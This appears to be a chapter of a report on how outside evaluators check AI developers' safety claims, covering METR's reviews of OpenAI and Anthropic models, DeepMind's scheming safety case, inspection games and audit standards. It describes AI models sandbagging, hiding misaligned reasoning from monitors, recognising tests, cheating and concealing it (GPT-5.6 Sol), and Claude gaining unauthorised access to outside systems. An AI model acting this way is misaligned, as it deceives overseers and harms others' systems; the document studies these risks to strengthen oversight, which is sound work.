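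Developers can also have reasons to withhold information that are unrelated to a bad result. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) warns that releasing the exact prompts used to attack a model's safeguards can help people misuse the model, and that developers could train on the prompts. A reader should therefore not treat missing prompts as a bad sign, but these reasons would not justify withholding an overall score. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that uncertainty about the cost of disclosure can even lead firms to reveal bad news systematically.

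Competition can discourage a developer from warning others about a real danger it has found. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The warning helped defenders, but it also showed competitors what Anthropic could build. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models this choice. A warning prompts others to protect themselves, which benefits the developer too, but it may also make a rival speed up, which hurts the developer more if it has a valuable lead. Suppose the benefit is worth 5 and a rival is certain to speed up, so that an ordinary developer loses 2 and a leading one loses 4. The ordinary developer will then issue a warning if preparing it costs less than 3, but the leader will do so only if it costs less than 1. The public may therefore hear least from the developers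 with the most advanced models, and should not take the absence of a warning to mean that there is no danger.

Unravelling also requires readers to notice what is missing and draw the right conclusion. In the experiments in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), people with private information revealed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not. Many recipients were not sceptical enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market in which participants chose whether to hand decisions to one of ten AI systems of varying quality. Showing them each system's accuracy but not the quality of its data helped them avoid bad systems, though less so when most of the systems were bad. Even when shown both, participants handed over only about 58% of decisions to systems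 that were right 90% of the time. Ordinary customers may therefore misread both silence and full disclosure, which is another reason to have specialists interpret the evidence.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined the safety policies of 12 AI companies and found that none committed to letting outside evaluators report independently and without suppression. Under such policies, the lack of a critical outside report is weak evidence that a model is safe, since the company may have suppressed one without outsiders knowing.

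### When spot checks are enough

An inspector doesn't have to examine every statement to discourage lying. Suppose that a developer would gain 10 from a false statement and pay a penalty of 100 if caught, and that an inspection detects 80% of lies. If *p* is the share of statements inspected, chosen at random, the expected penalty for a lie is *p* × 0.8 × 100. This exceeds the gain when

$$p > \frac{10}{0.8 \times 100} = 12.5\%$$

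Inspecting slightly more than one statement in eight therefore removes the incentive to lie. In the version used by *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), a speaker who is caught also forfeits the gain, so inspecting about 11.4% of statements would be enough. But if the penalty were below 12.5, a speaker would still gain by lying even if the inspector examined every statement. A developer that stands to gain billions from an early release may need to face a very large penalty, whether from the law or from lost business.

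*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) applies the same reasoning to ticket inspections on Munich's public transport. If inspectors catch every fare dodger they check, they can deter fare dodging by checking a share of passengers equal to the fare divided by the fine. Munich's figures came close to this, but some fare dodgers learned to recognise the inspectors and avoid them. Developers could also avoid inspection if they could predict which claims an inspector would check.

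Spot checks also seem pointless when they work. If nobody lies, an inspector who wants to save money will be tempted to stop checking, and then lying becomes worthwhile again. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes how an inspector can gain by committing to a strategy and announcing it in advance. For safety claims, the inspector would announce what share of claims it will inspect, but not which ones.

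In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues studied 473 plants and randomly put half of them under new rules for pollution audits. These plants could no longer choose their auditors, who received a flat fee from a central pool. The auditors knew that independent engineers would recheck a random 20% of their readings without warning, and in the second year their pay depended on accuracy. Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported readings as within the limit. The new rules cut such false reports by 80%, and the plants reduced their pollution. Because the changes were tested together, we can't tell how much of this was due to the spot checks. Some auditors worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not simply come from hiring more honest people.

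Spot checks don't deter honest mistakes, because the developer believes what it is saying. If all 60 false statements in the earlier example were honest mistakes, inspecting 12.5% of the developer's claims would catch about six of them. The chance that a claim was false would fall only from 6.4% to 5.8%, compared with 1.3% if the inspector examined every claim. Even a penalty for careless testing would not lead developers to find flaws that nobody knew to look for.

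Repeated spot checks find more faults than a single check. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers an auditor who examines 8 of a company's 20 controls each year and detects 80% of the faults in those. The auditor has a 32% chance of finding a particular fault in one year and about a 69% chance within three. The paper recommends making each check more reliable, or directing checks to where faults are likely, instead of hiring more auditors. The better choice depends on cost, because the yearly chance is the share of controls examined multiplied by the detection rate, so doubling either has the same effect. Taking three years to find a fault may be acceptable in record-keeping, but a dangerous model could do its harm in the first week. Spot checks are therefore best suited to frequent, routine claims that a developer could hardly get wrong by accident, such as whether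 it logged every test. A claim that could lead to disaster if mistaken needs its own inspection.

### Three reports of one statement

Suppose a reader looks for more support for the developer's claim and finds the claim repeated in an evaluator's summary, a customer's risk review and a newspaper article. The evaluator, the customer and the journalist all took it from the system card without checking it. Like the guru's disciples in Goldman's example, they would have repeated it even if it had been false, so the chance that it is false is still 6.4%.

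A reader who mistook them for three independent sources, each as reliable as the developer, would instead multiply the original odds of 9 to 1 by 1.63 three times, even without counting the system card itself. The result is about 39 to 1, or a 2.5% chance that the claim is false. Most of that apparent reduction in doubt comes from counting the same evidence three times.

If the evaluator had inspected the claim and would have caught 80% of errors, its agreement would be worth far more. It would agree with every true claim but only 20% of false ones, so its agreement would multiply the odds that the claim is true by five and reduce the risk that it is false to 1.3%. A second inspection could reduce that risk to about 0.3% if it would catch 80% of the errors the first one missed. If both evaluators used the same flawed method, the risk might stay at 1.3%. Even evaluators with separate staff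 and tests can make the same mistake if the developer gives them both a version of the model that refuses the dangerous tasks.

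## What outside evaluators take on the developer's word

An outside evaluator can run its own tests on a model, but only the developer knows how it trained the model, which tools its staff use with the model and what they have seen it do. METR therefore sends developers a list of statements to confirm, and its conclusions depend partly on the answers.

### OpenAI's assurances about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

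In November 2025 METR evaluated whether GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming, could speed up AI research more than tenfold, or could obtain the money and computers it needs to run independently and stop people from shutting it down. METR concluded that the model was a low-risk step beyond its predecessor, GPT-5. It also thought that OpenAI's models of the next six months would probably pose neither danger unless progress suddenly sped up.

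METR measured a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 42 minutes and projected it forward. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it will be

$$h(t) = h_0 \times 2^{t/d}$$

where *h*₀ is the horizon at the start. METR combined many plausible starting values and growth rates, took a figure near the top of the resulting range, and got a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It allowed up to 20 hours for other ways of making the projection, and judged that even a model with a 20-hour horizon would fall short of what either danger requires.

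Any error in *h*₀ carries over to the forecast. If METR had measured only two-thirds of the model's real ability, the worst case would rise to about 20 hours and eliminate the margin. METR needed reasons to think it had not underestimated the model by that much, and some of them came from OpenAI. METR published a table of five assumptions, with a summary of what OpenAI had told it about each.

METR assumed that training had not made its results misleading, and OpenAI said it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities. If OpenAI had suppressed them, the figure of 2 hours 42 minutes would describe a weakened model and the forecast would also be too low, but test scores alone would not reveal the problem.

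OpenAI also said it had put no direct pressure on the model in training to hide misaligned reasoning (reasoning about goals its developers did not intend). METR needed this assurance to check for sandbagging, which is underperforming on purpose. It examined 81 reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working on a problem, and found no sign of sandbagging. In earlier work, METR's automated monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging. If the monitor raised no false alarms, an honest model would be nearly five times as likely as a sandbagging one to produce a clean trace.

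But this holds only if a sandbagging model writes down what it is doing. A model penalized in training for such remarks may learn to omit them and still sandbag, in which case their absence from the trace is no evidence of honesty. Even without such training, a simple decision to underperform might not appear in the trace. METR (2025) found that automated monitoring detects complex reasoning more reliably than simple reasoning.

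METR also assumed that the model was not much better than existing models at sandbagging or tampering with evidence. OpenAI said that the abilities METR measured fitted the trend in effective compute, an estimate of how much computing power the same performance would take with a fixed set of algorithms. OpenAI also said it knew of no particular reason to think the reasoning traces were harder to monitor than METR would assume. If either statement was false, METR's experience with weaker models would be a poor guide, and METR could no longer say that a deceptive model would probably leave evidence.

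METR also had to assume that OpenAI's researchers knew nothing that contradicted METR's results. OpenAI confirmed this, and said it had shared any elicitation technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. If it had withheld one, OpenAI's staff would be using a more capable system than the one METR measured, and METR's time horizon would only be a lower bound. METR tested the model with OpenAI's own Codex harness, and it seemed to do worse than with METR's, but this test could not rule out better tools that OpenAI had not disclosed.

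The table also covers the model's opportunities for sabotage inside OpenAI. The company said it did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, or let it perform security-critical functions without some human oversight. If that was untrue, the model might have been able to tamper with the evidence OpenAI used to answer METR's other questions. METR's view that serious tampering was unlikely would then depend on the model being too unreliable to carry it out.

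METR says only that OpenAI shared confidential information related to the assumptions behind the 20-hour limit. Before OpenAI told it anything, METR had allowed for OpenAI using equally capable models internally 60 days before release. OpenAI's disclosure made METR more confident. If that information was wrong, the six-month forecast would lose support, but the measurement of the current model would still hold. Readers can't judge this assurance because they don't know what OpenAI said.

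METR stated below the table that it had not independently verified any of this and assumed it was true, so its conclusion is conditional. Suppose OpenAI's answer on each of the five assumptions had a 95% chance of being right and any errors were unrelated. The chance that all five were right would be only about 77%. One wrong answer would not make the model dangerous, and METR had other evidence. For example, the model and an earlier version of it failed all ten attempts at two long programming projects. But a reader who sees only "low risk" in a summary does not learn that the conclusion depends on OpenAI's answers being right.

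METR had little time to check what OpenAI told it. It sent its questions on November 5, received answers to the most critical ones on November 10, and gave OpenAI a draft report on November 14. During that period, OpenAI warned METR that a bug might have affected the checkpoint being tested and that METR should ideally rerun the tests. The warning was candid, and METR might not have found the bug by itself. METR also had to take OpenAI's word for which checkpoint was the final one.

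### One assessment built on another

The checklist goes back to METR's evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025, which also relied on assurances from OpenAI. METR concluded in that evaluation that modest further development was unlikely to be dangerous, so in November it mainly asked whether GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was a modest step. If OpenAI gave a wrong answer about GPT-5, that error could make the November conclusion wrong even if everything OpenAI said in November was true.

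METR defined a modest step as a gain no larger than the one from OpenAI's earlier model o3 to GPT-5, with no important change in the model's architecture or in what it could access. METR could measure the gain itself but depended on OpenAI to disclose any change in the architecture.

When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it had a newer questionnaire, written for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and OpenAI supplied updated answers to the key claims in it. Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and OpenAI detected this and told METR about it. METR (2026) found this reassuring, reasoning that OpenAI would probably also notice something worse, such as a model that systematically sought power.

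This reasoning depends on OpenAI having monitored its internal use of the model widely, shared the incidents it found, and not trained Sol to keep faults out of its reasoning traces. If OpenAI had trained Sol this way, the visible faults might only be the ones Sol had not yet learned to hide. METR therefore said that a future model with far fewer visible faults could worry it more. It added that testing before release cannot show whether models are merely getting better at evading the monitors, because an evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems to find out.

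### Reviewing Anthropic's case for safety

An evaluator can also start from the developer's own argument and look for weaknesses in it. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) made such an argument about Claude Opus 4 and Anthropic's other deployed models in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. They concluded that there was a very low, though not fully negligible, risk that the models would act against their developers' intentions in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. They argued that Opus 4 was unreliable on long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning on them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

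For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR unredacted drafts of the report and of a critique by Anthropic's own stress-testing team. It also shared sample data from its alignment tests and the internal evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not crossed an autonomy threshold. METR could compare the full report with the version meant for the public. It judged the redactions justified on balance and confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred, so the public did not have to rely on Anthropic's word alone that nothing else was missing.

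METR also asked Anthropic to confirm ten assumptions. It printed the assumptions in an appendix but could not publish Anthropic's answers. One assumption was that nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform at any point in training, and that Anthropic had run monitoring that should have detected this. The monitoring is essential because a company that never looked for this behavior could truthfully say it had seen none. Another was that Anthropic had shared everything its researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model's autonomous abilities might be. A developer that confirmed this while hiding a relevant fact could not later say that METR had failed to ask about it.

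To check Anthropic's answers, METR asked the company to let its employees see them, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. It also got permission to interview employees who had not seen the answers and so could not repeat them. Anthropic asked for volunteers with relevant knowledge, and METR could contact these and other employees privately.

METR had noticed no substantial inconsistencies when it published, but this is weak evidence because it had interviewed only one person. If a fifth of the relevant staff knew about a problem, interviewing one randomly chosen staff member would miss it 80% of the time, and interviewing ten would miss it about 11% of the time. The people who volunteer for interviews may also be those with nothing awkward to report.

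METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or anything it relied on, such as the Opus 4 system card. Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policies covered the report, and that it had received no reports of noncompliance with its main safety policy relating to sabotage risks or safeguards. The reply is narrower than the question, since an employee might have complained about some other part of the system card. A lack of complaints is reassuring only if staff know how to complain and feel safe doing so.

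Anthropic first said that its training had put negligible pressure on reasoning traces. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of its report, and METR later attributed the mistake to miscommunication inside the company. One of METR's remaining objections was that Opus 4 might have learned to keep misaligned goals out of its written reasoning, a possibility Anthropic treated as very unlikely in its argument.

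OpenAI had to answer a similar question about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and METR did not verify its answer. That answer may well have been correct, but Anthropic's first answer was apparently honest too, and it changed only because METR asked for more.

METR graded its criticisms as minor, significant or critical. A minor issue was very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion, a significant one created real doubt about a particular claim, and a critical one would probably affect the main conclusion. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 minor, 3 significant and no critical ones. Anthropic had addressed many of the original criticisms, but some of the final ones were new, so METR dropped more than the difference between the two totals. Answering these objections improved Anthropic's argument but didn't change the model.

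METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low, but when it announced the review, it acknowledged that it had assumed good faith for many of Anthropic's claims. For example, it could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much effective compute had grown between models. METR also acknowledged that its current practices would not work against a developer trying to game the process. A review like this can catch honest mistakes, as the question about reasoning traces did, but a company willing to lie in writing and choose cooperative interviewees could probably pass it.

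### What changed in 2026

Anthropic also wrote a sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, and METR reviewed two drafts. The March edition of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that most of the evidence was clearly presented and that more analysis would help in some places. METR (2026) expected the public report to match the March draft in content, and promised another review if any changes materially affected its opinion. Without such a promise, a developer could get a favourable review and then change the report.

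Neither METR nor Anthropic knew about everything that had happened with Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes tests in which testers told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. In July, after searching roughly 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, staff collecting transcripts for METR found a set that the search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

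That was before METR reviewed Anthropic's case for the model in February and March. If METR had asked then whether Anthropic knew of any such incident, an honest "no" would have led METR to believe, wrongly, that none had occurred. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. As with the reasoning traces, Anthropic discovered its mistake because of a request from METR.

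In May METR published a much less favourable review, of the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. METR (2026) did not think that the section adequately supported its conclusion about catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 and weaker models. Part of the problem was a survey about how people used the model. According to METR, the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and because people tend to answer such surveys inaccurately. Even if Anthropic reported the replies faithfully, it was relying on the word of people who were badly placed to judge what they were asked about. METR's verdict does not mean that the risk was high, since a conclusion can be true even when the evidence for it is weak.

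Access varied even between reviews of a single document. For METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its August 2026 report, so they saw only what Anthropic chose to put in it. They called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept their conclusions, so readers could see everything METR had to say.

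By the time that review appeared in October, Anthropic had begun to offer more access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said the company had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, to narrow the gap between what evaluators and the company understood about its systems.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on the private version of the August report and extensive internal data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two reviews covered different sections, so nobody can tell how much of this disagreement came from the extra access. Still, METR could compare Anthropic's argument with evidence that Anthropic had not selected for the report.

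The wider assessment that METR published on the same day required its readers to trust METR more, even though METR had to trust Anthropic less than before. Anthropic let METR state its highest-level conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to put it together, so competent people could easily disagree about what it showed.

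### A review from the outside

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, had much less material to work with. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Google DeepMind had published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend.

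The six reviewers had backgrounds in safety engineering, AI governance and machine learning, and for some it was their first safety case. Each spent about a day a week on it for three months, which adds up to roughly four months of full-time work for the whole group. They relied on published documents. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they began and could comment on their draft near the end.

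Let *H* mean that the model can cause severe harm by scheming, *S* that it is as stealthy as the most skilled humans, and *A* that it has basic situational awareness, such as knowing when people are monitoring it. DeepMind's argument then has this form:

$$H \rightarrow (S \land A), \qquad \lnot S \lor \lnot A, \qquad \text{therefore } \lnot H$$

The argument is that severe harm would require both abilities and the model lacks at least one of them, so it cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind's tests measured the two abilities but could not show that severe harm requires both. An evaluator who repeated every test and got the same scores would still not have checked that assumption.

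Barrett and colleagues looked for counterexamples to this claim. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. Both events required access to an important system and a failure of the ordinary checks, but no skill at concealment.

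CrowdStrike's update caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in Britain alone, which is above the $1 billion at which the reviewers call harm severe if nobody is hurt. The Knight Capital loss was below that level. DeepMind could reply that both were accidents, and that people would watch more closely for deliberate sabotage. But if one bad change can do as much damage as CrowdStrike's, a model might only need to make a harmful change look like an ordinary bug. The example does not prove that Gemini could do this, but it weakens the claim that only an exceptionally stealthy model would be dangerous.

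The reviewers thought DeepMind's tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini did not reliably show the two abilities on those tasks. They found only weak support for the claim that it lacked them in real use, partly because DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging.

They also could not tell exactly what DeepMind was claiming. The paper did not define severe harm or specify whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory. "Internal deployment" could have meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. DeepMind did not explain when the case would expire, even though developers are trying to improve some of the abilities the model supposedly lacked.

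Some of this criticism may be too strict. The reviewers judged the paper by the standards of a real deployment decision, but they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to make one or meant it as research. They acknowledged that the gaps reflected the state of the field. DeepMind may also have had a hazard analysis and a description of its oversight that it did not publish. From outside, the reviewers could show only that the published argument was incomplete.

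The paper's main request to developers is to state what decision a safety case supports, define the harm, describe the system and where it will operate, and identify the weakest parts of the argument. If a developer must keep some evidence confidential, it should disclose that the evidence exists, explain its role and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers. Reviewers should work out how the system could cause harm before they read the developer's analysis, so that the analysis does not limit what they look for. For high-stakes decisions, the paper also asks for evidence about the developer's organisation and working methods, because tests of a model's behaviour are not enough on their own.

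### Confirming a result and testing it independently

When an evaluator confirms a developer's work, it reads the argument, questions staff, inspects records or repeats calculations. If it agrees, readers can be more confident that the developer's evidence supports the conclusion, but they learn much less about whether the developer looked in the right places. An evaluator that chooses its own threats, tasks and methods can find problems the developer never considered.

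For METR's 2025 review, Anthropic gave METR evidence of how accurate Anthropic's monitors were. METR considered testing the monitors on its own collection of model misbehaviour, but after consulting Anthropic's researchers decided that the examples did not closely match what the monitors were meant to detect. It therefore examined only the evidence Anthropic supplied.

METR reports that in March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, also spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring and found new weaknesses. Reading Anthropic's accuracy figures more carefully would probably not have revealed the vulnerabilities in its systems, because a monitor's record against familiar misbehaviour is weak evidence of how it will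 handle an attack nobody has tried.

Independent testing is not always the better choice, because it cannot settle claims about the company's own conduct, and an outsider without the developer's experience may do a poor job of drawing out a model's abilities. METR evaluated models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes Qwen, without either company's involvement. Neither company could influence the result or veto the report, but METR also had no one to tell it about a bug or a better way to run the model.

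An evaluation is strongest when outsiders run their own tests where they can and confirm the developer's claims about facts inside the company. METR partly did this in its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It used its own tasks and scoring, but for OpenAI's training and internal tools it relied mostly on assurances it had not confirmed.

### How financial auditors treat the same problem

Company auditors have long dealt with statements that only management can make. International Standard on Auditing 580, *Written Representations*, requires them to obtain a letter in which management confirms, among other things, that it has given the auditor all the relevant information and access. Under the standard, such statements are necessary evidence but are not sufficient on their own for any matter they cover, and even a reliable letter does not reduce the other evidence an auditor needs. If management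 writes that the company has $10 million in the bank, the auditor still needs evidence from the bank.

Auditors still need management's statement because they cannot discover everything independently, and because a refusal to give it is informative. If management will not confirm that it has provided all relevant information, the auditor must disclaim an opinion, which means telling readers that it cannot say whether the accounts are sound. The auditor must do the same if it doubts management's integrity so seriously that it considers these statements unreliable.

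METR's checklist resembles the auditor's letter, but METR sometimes had little other evidence. The reasoning traces gave it its own evidence about sandbagging, and trying another harness gave it some evidence about elicitation. For the claim that OpenAI had not suppressed the model's abilities, it had little more than scores that fitted the trend. For the claim that OpenAI had withheld no powerful internal tool, it had only OpenAI's word and some test scores OpenAI supplied. METR was open about this and described the work as a pilot. A financial auditor could not give a clean opinion with so little support for a key number in the accounts.

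The standard also covers what happened with Anthropic's reasoning traces. When other evidence contradicts a statement by management, the auditor must resolve the conflict or, if it cannot, reconsider how far to trust management's other statements. Even if Anthropic's first answer was wrong because of miscommunication between teams, its answers to other questions about training could be wrong for the same reason, and METR would have reason to ask who supplied them.

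Auditors may accept a statement made "to the best of our knowledge" only if they are satisfied that the people making it have the right responsibilities and know the subject. Many of the assurances METR received were qualified this way, such as OpenAI's statement that it knew of no evidence against METR's results. METR's table attributes these assurances to OpenAI without naming anyone, so readers cannot tell whether they came from the people who trained the model or from a policy team that asked a few of those people.

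## How much access an auditor needs for each kind of claim

How much an evaluator needs to see depends on what the developer is claiming. An AI evaluator usually has nobody outside the company to ask, whereas a financial auditor can write to the company's bank. The developer also decides who may see the evidence inside the company.

Evaluators most often get access to the finished model, which they question much as a customer would. A developer may also show them the model's unedited reasoning. Access to internals means seeing the numbers inside the model, such as its weights (the values it learned in training) and its activations (the values it computes while handling an input). Some evaluators also get checkpoints and training data, logs of how staff use the model, or interviews with staff and records of their decisions.

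One kind of access can't replace another. An auditor with all of a model's weights could not tell from them whether its developer had ignored a warning. The minutes of every meeting might show that, but the auditor might still not know whether the model can break into a network.

| Claim | Least access that can test it fairly | What the evaluator still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do a dangerous task | Finished model | Very little |
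| The model cannot do it | A version that does not refuse, raw reasoning, good tools and enough time | That the developer has no better way of using the model |
| The safeguards hold | The exact set-up that customers will get | That the developer does not change it afterwards |
| The model has no hidden goals | Internals, checkpoints and training data | That existing methods would find such goals |
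| Training did not reward deception | Training data and a record of the developer's interventions | That the record is complete |
| The model has not misbehaved inside the company | Logs of internal use | That the logs cover all use |
| The company followed its own policy | Documents and private conversations with staff | That staff speak freely |

Access to the right version of a model can matter more than deep access to its internals. To test a claim about safeguards, OpenAI recommends using the strongest credible attack and reporting which configuration the evaluator attacked, by what method and with how much effort. None of this requires the model's weights. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute could not properly test the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with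 them, and that its own campaigns with external testers confirmed the launch version blocked every verified high-severity method of getting hacking help. That may be true, but the public had only OpenAI's word for it. The institute would have learned more about this claim from a few days of testing the launch version than from months of testing an earlier one.

### Grading access and grading confidence

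A phrase like "externally tested" can describe very different amounts of access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates three aspects of access: what the evaluator can do with the model, what the developer tells the evaluator about it, and how much time the evaluator has. With black-box access, the evaluator sees only the model's output, sometimes including its reasoning. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, and white-box access adds all of them and the ability to train the model further.

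Grey-box access can include log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to choose each token. An evaluator can use them to calculate the chance of a particular answer directly, which helps when the answer is rare. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts, an evaluator who samples 100 answers has about a 90% chance of never seeing it, and would need about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The calculation works best for short answers, because a long one could be worded in countless ways.

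Charnock and colleagues combine model access and information into three levels. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, which they think might suit a minor update or a model that poses little systemic risk. AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, for a model with a significant jump in ability. AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information, for a larger jump or a release decision that depends on the evaluation.

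These levels are also an attempt to interpret the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not say what that means in practice. The Code mentions "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes, and Charnock and colleagues believe these correspond to AL1, AL2 and AL3. If they are right, "best practice" is the lowest of the three standards, and someone reading a compliance statement would be unlikely to realize this.

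Choosing the level of access by the model's risk is circular, because the evaluation may be meant to find out how risky the model is. A developer that wrongly believed a model was a minor update would give evaluators the access least likely to correct the mistake. Choosing the level by the claim would be safer. If a developer says that a model has no hidden goals, the evaluator needs enough access to check that claim, however small the update.

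Real arrangements also mix levels of access. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR could use the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, read the model's raw reasoning, and consult a guide to setting up OpenAI's own harness. All of this came through an ordinary programming interface, so METR's access to the model was black-box, but it had much more than minimal information.

Access is only a means to confidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to grade how much confidence an audit provides.

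| Level | What the audit offers | Recommendation in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Conclusions mainly about a particular system, relying heavily on what the company provides | Baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader view of company-wide risk | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions, and examination of the full range of relevant systems and processes | Not yet feasible; needs research and pilots |
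| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out materially significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible; needs research and pilots |

Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of practice when they wrote. METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which relied on a table of unverified assurances from OpenAI, seems to fit that level. Even an AAL-2 audit could miss serious deception by the developer, which only AAL-4 rules out. A reader told that a developer "passed an audit" therefore needs to know the level, because an AAL-1 audit assumes much of the honesty that a sceptical reader wants the auditor to check.

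Brundage and colleagues propose auditing the whole company, including its security, computing hardware and the way it makes safety decisions, because a sound test of one component can lead to a false conclusion about the rest. For example, a model might behave well in every test while the company leaves its weights poorly protected against theft.

They also want each audit finding to list its assumptions and expire automatically when one of them stops being true, which could happen within days or weeks. Slow-moving matters such as governance would get periodic deep reviews, with an extra one after a new release or serious incident. Automated checks would track whatever changes daily.

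### What tests of a finished model leave open

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that no test of a model's outputs can show that the model has no hidden objectives. A model that hides an objective during every test produces the same results as a model that never had one.

The Bayesian reasoning used earlier for developers' assurances shows how far this argument goes. Let *N* mean that the model has no hidden objective, and let *T* be a clean record on *n* tests. Suppose that a model with a hidden objective would give itself away with probability *s* on each test, independently of the others, and that a model without one would always pass. The weight of the clean record is then

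$$\frac{P(T \mid N)}{P(T \mid \text{not } N)} = \frac{1}{(1-s)^n}$$

If the model never slips, *s* is zero and the fraction equals one, so even a million clean tests would provide no evidence against a hidden objective. But a model that slipped on average once in 1,000 tests would produce a clean record on 5,000 tests less than 1% of the time, so that record would multiply the odds against a hidden objective by almost 150.

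So tests of behaviour can be good evidence against clumsy deception. But nobody knows *s*, and the tests can't measure it. It is also probably smallest in the most worrying models because, as Apollo Research warns, a deceptive model that recognises a test may behave well only during that test. GPT-5.5 sometimes suspected it was being tested, but that is far from showing that it cheated.

Seth and Sankarapu call an assurance fragile if an independent party cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence does not justify inferring the developer's claim from the test results. A fragile claim may still be true. They accept that ordinary behavioural tests are enough to show that a model has an ability, or to set limits on its bias or robustness in specified conditions.

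An auditor needs little access to support a claim that something is present. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that time, Apollo found evidence that the version it tested was deliberately underperforming and strong evidence that this version could tell when it was being tested. If Apollo had found nothing, less than a week of testing would have been a poor basis for saying that the model never does either.

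Claims that a model is unable to do something require an intermediate level of access. Even after drawing out the model's abilities well, the evaluator must rule out that it is holding back, which raises the problem of hidden objectives again. If the model is too weak to plan to hold back, tests of the finished model may be enough. As models improve, the same test scores become weaker evidence of inability.

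Looking inside the model may help. Seth and Sankarapu cite research on linear probes, simple statistical tools that detect patterns in a model's activations. In realistic scenarios where models concealed something, probes detected 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Even at that accuracy, if only one response in 1,000 were deceptive, more than 90% of the flagged responses would be honest, and an evaluator would need time and context to sort through them. The researchers also had examples of deception to check the probes against, which an evaluator looking for an unknown goal would not have.

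In another experiment that Seth and Sankarapu describe, teams with access to the data and tools for studying a model's internals were much better at uncovering hidden objectives than a team without the data, so the data may have helped as much as the tools. Seth and Sankarapu think that methods for interpreting internals are not yet mature enough to verify these claims on their own. They want laws to limit reliance on behavioural tests, and they want developers to expand the access they already give voluntarily to include probes and comparisons of models before and after training.

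### Looking at the training run

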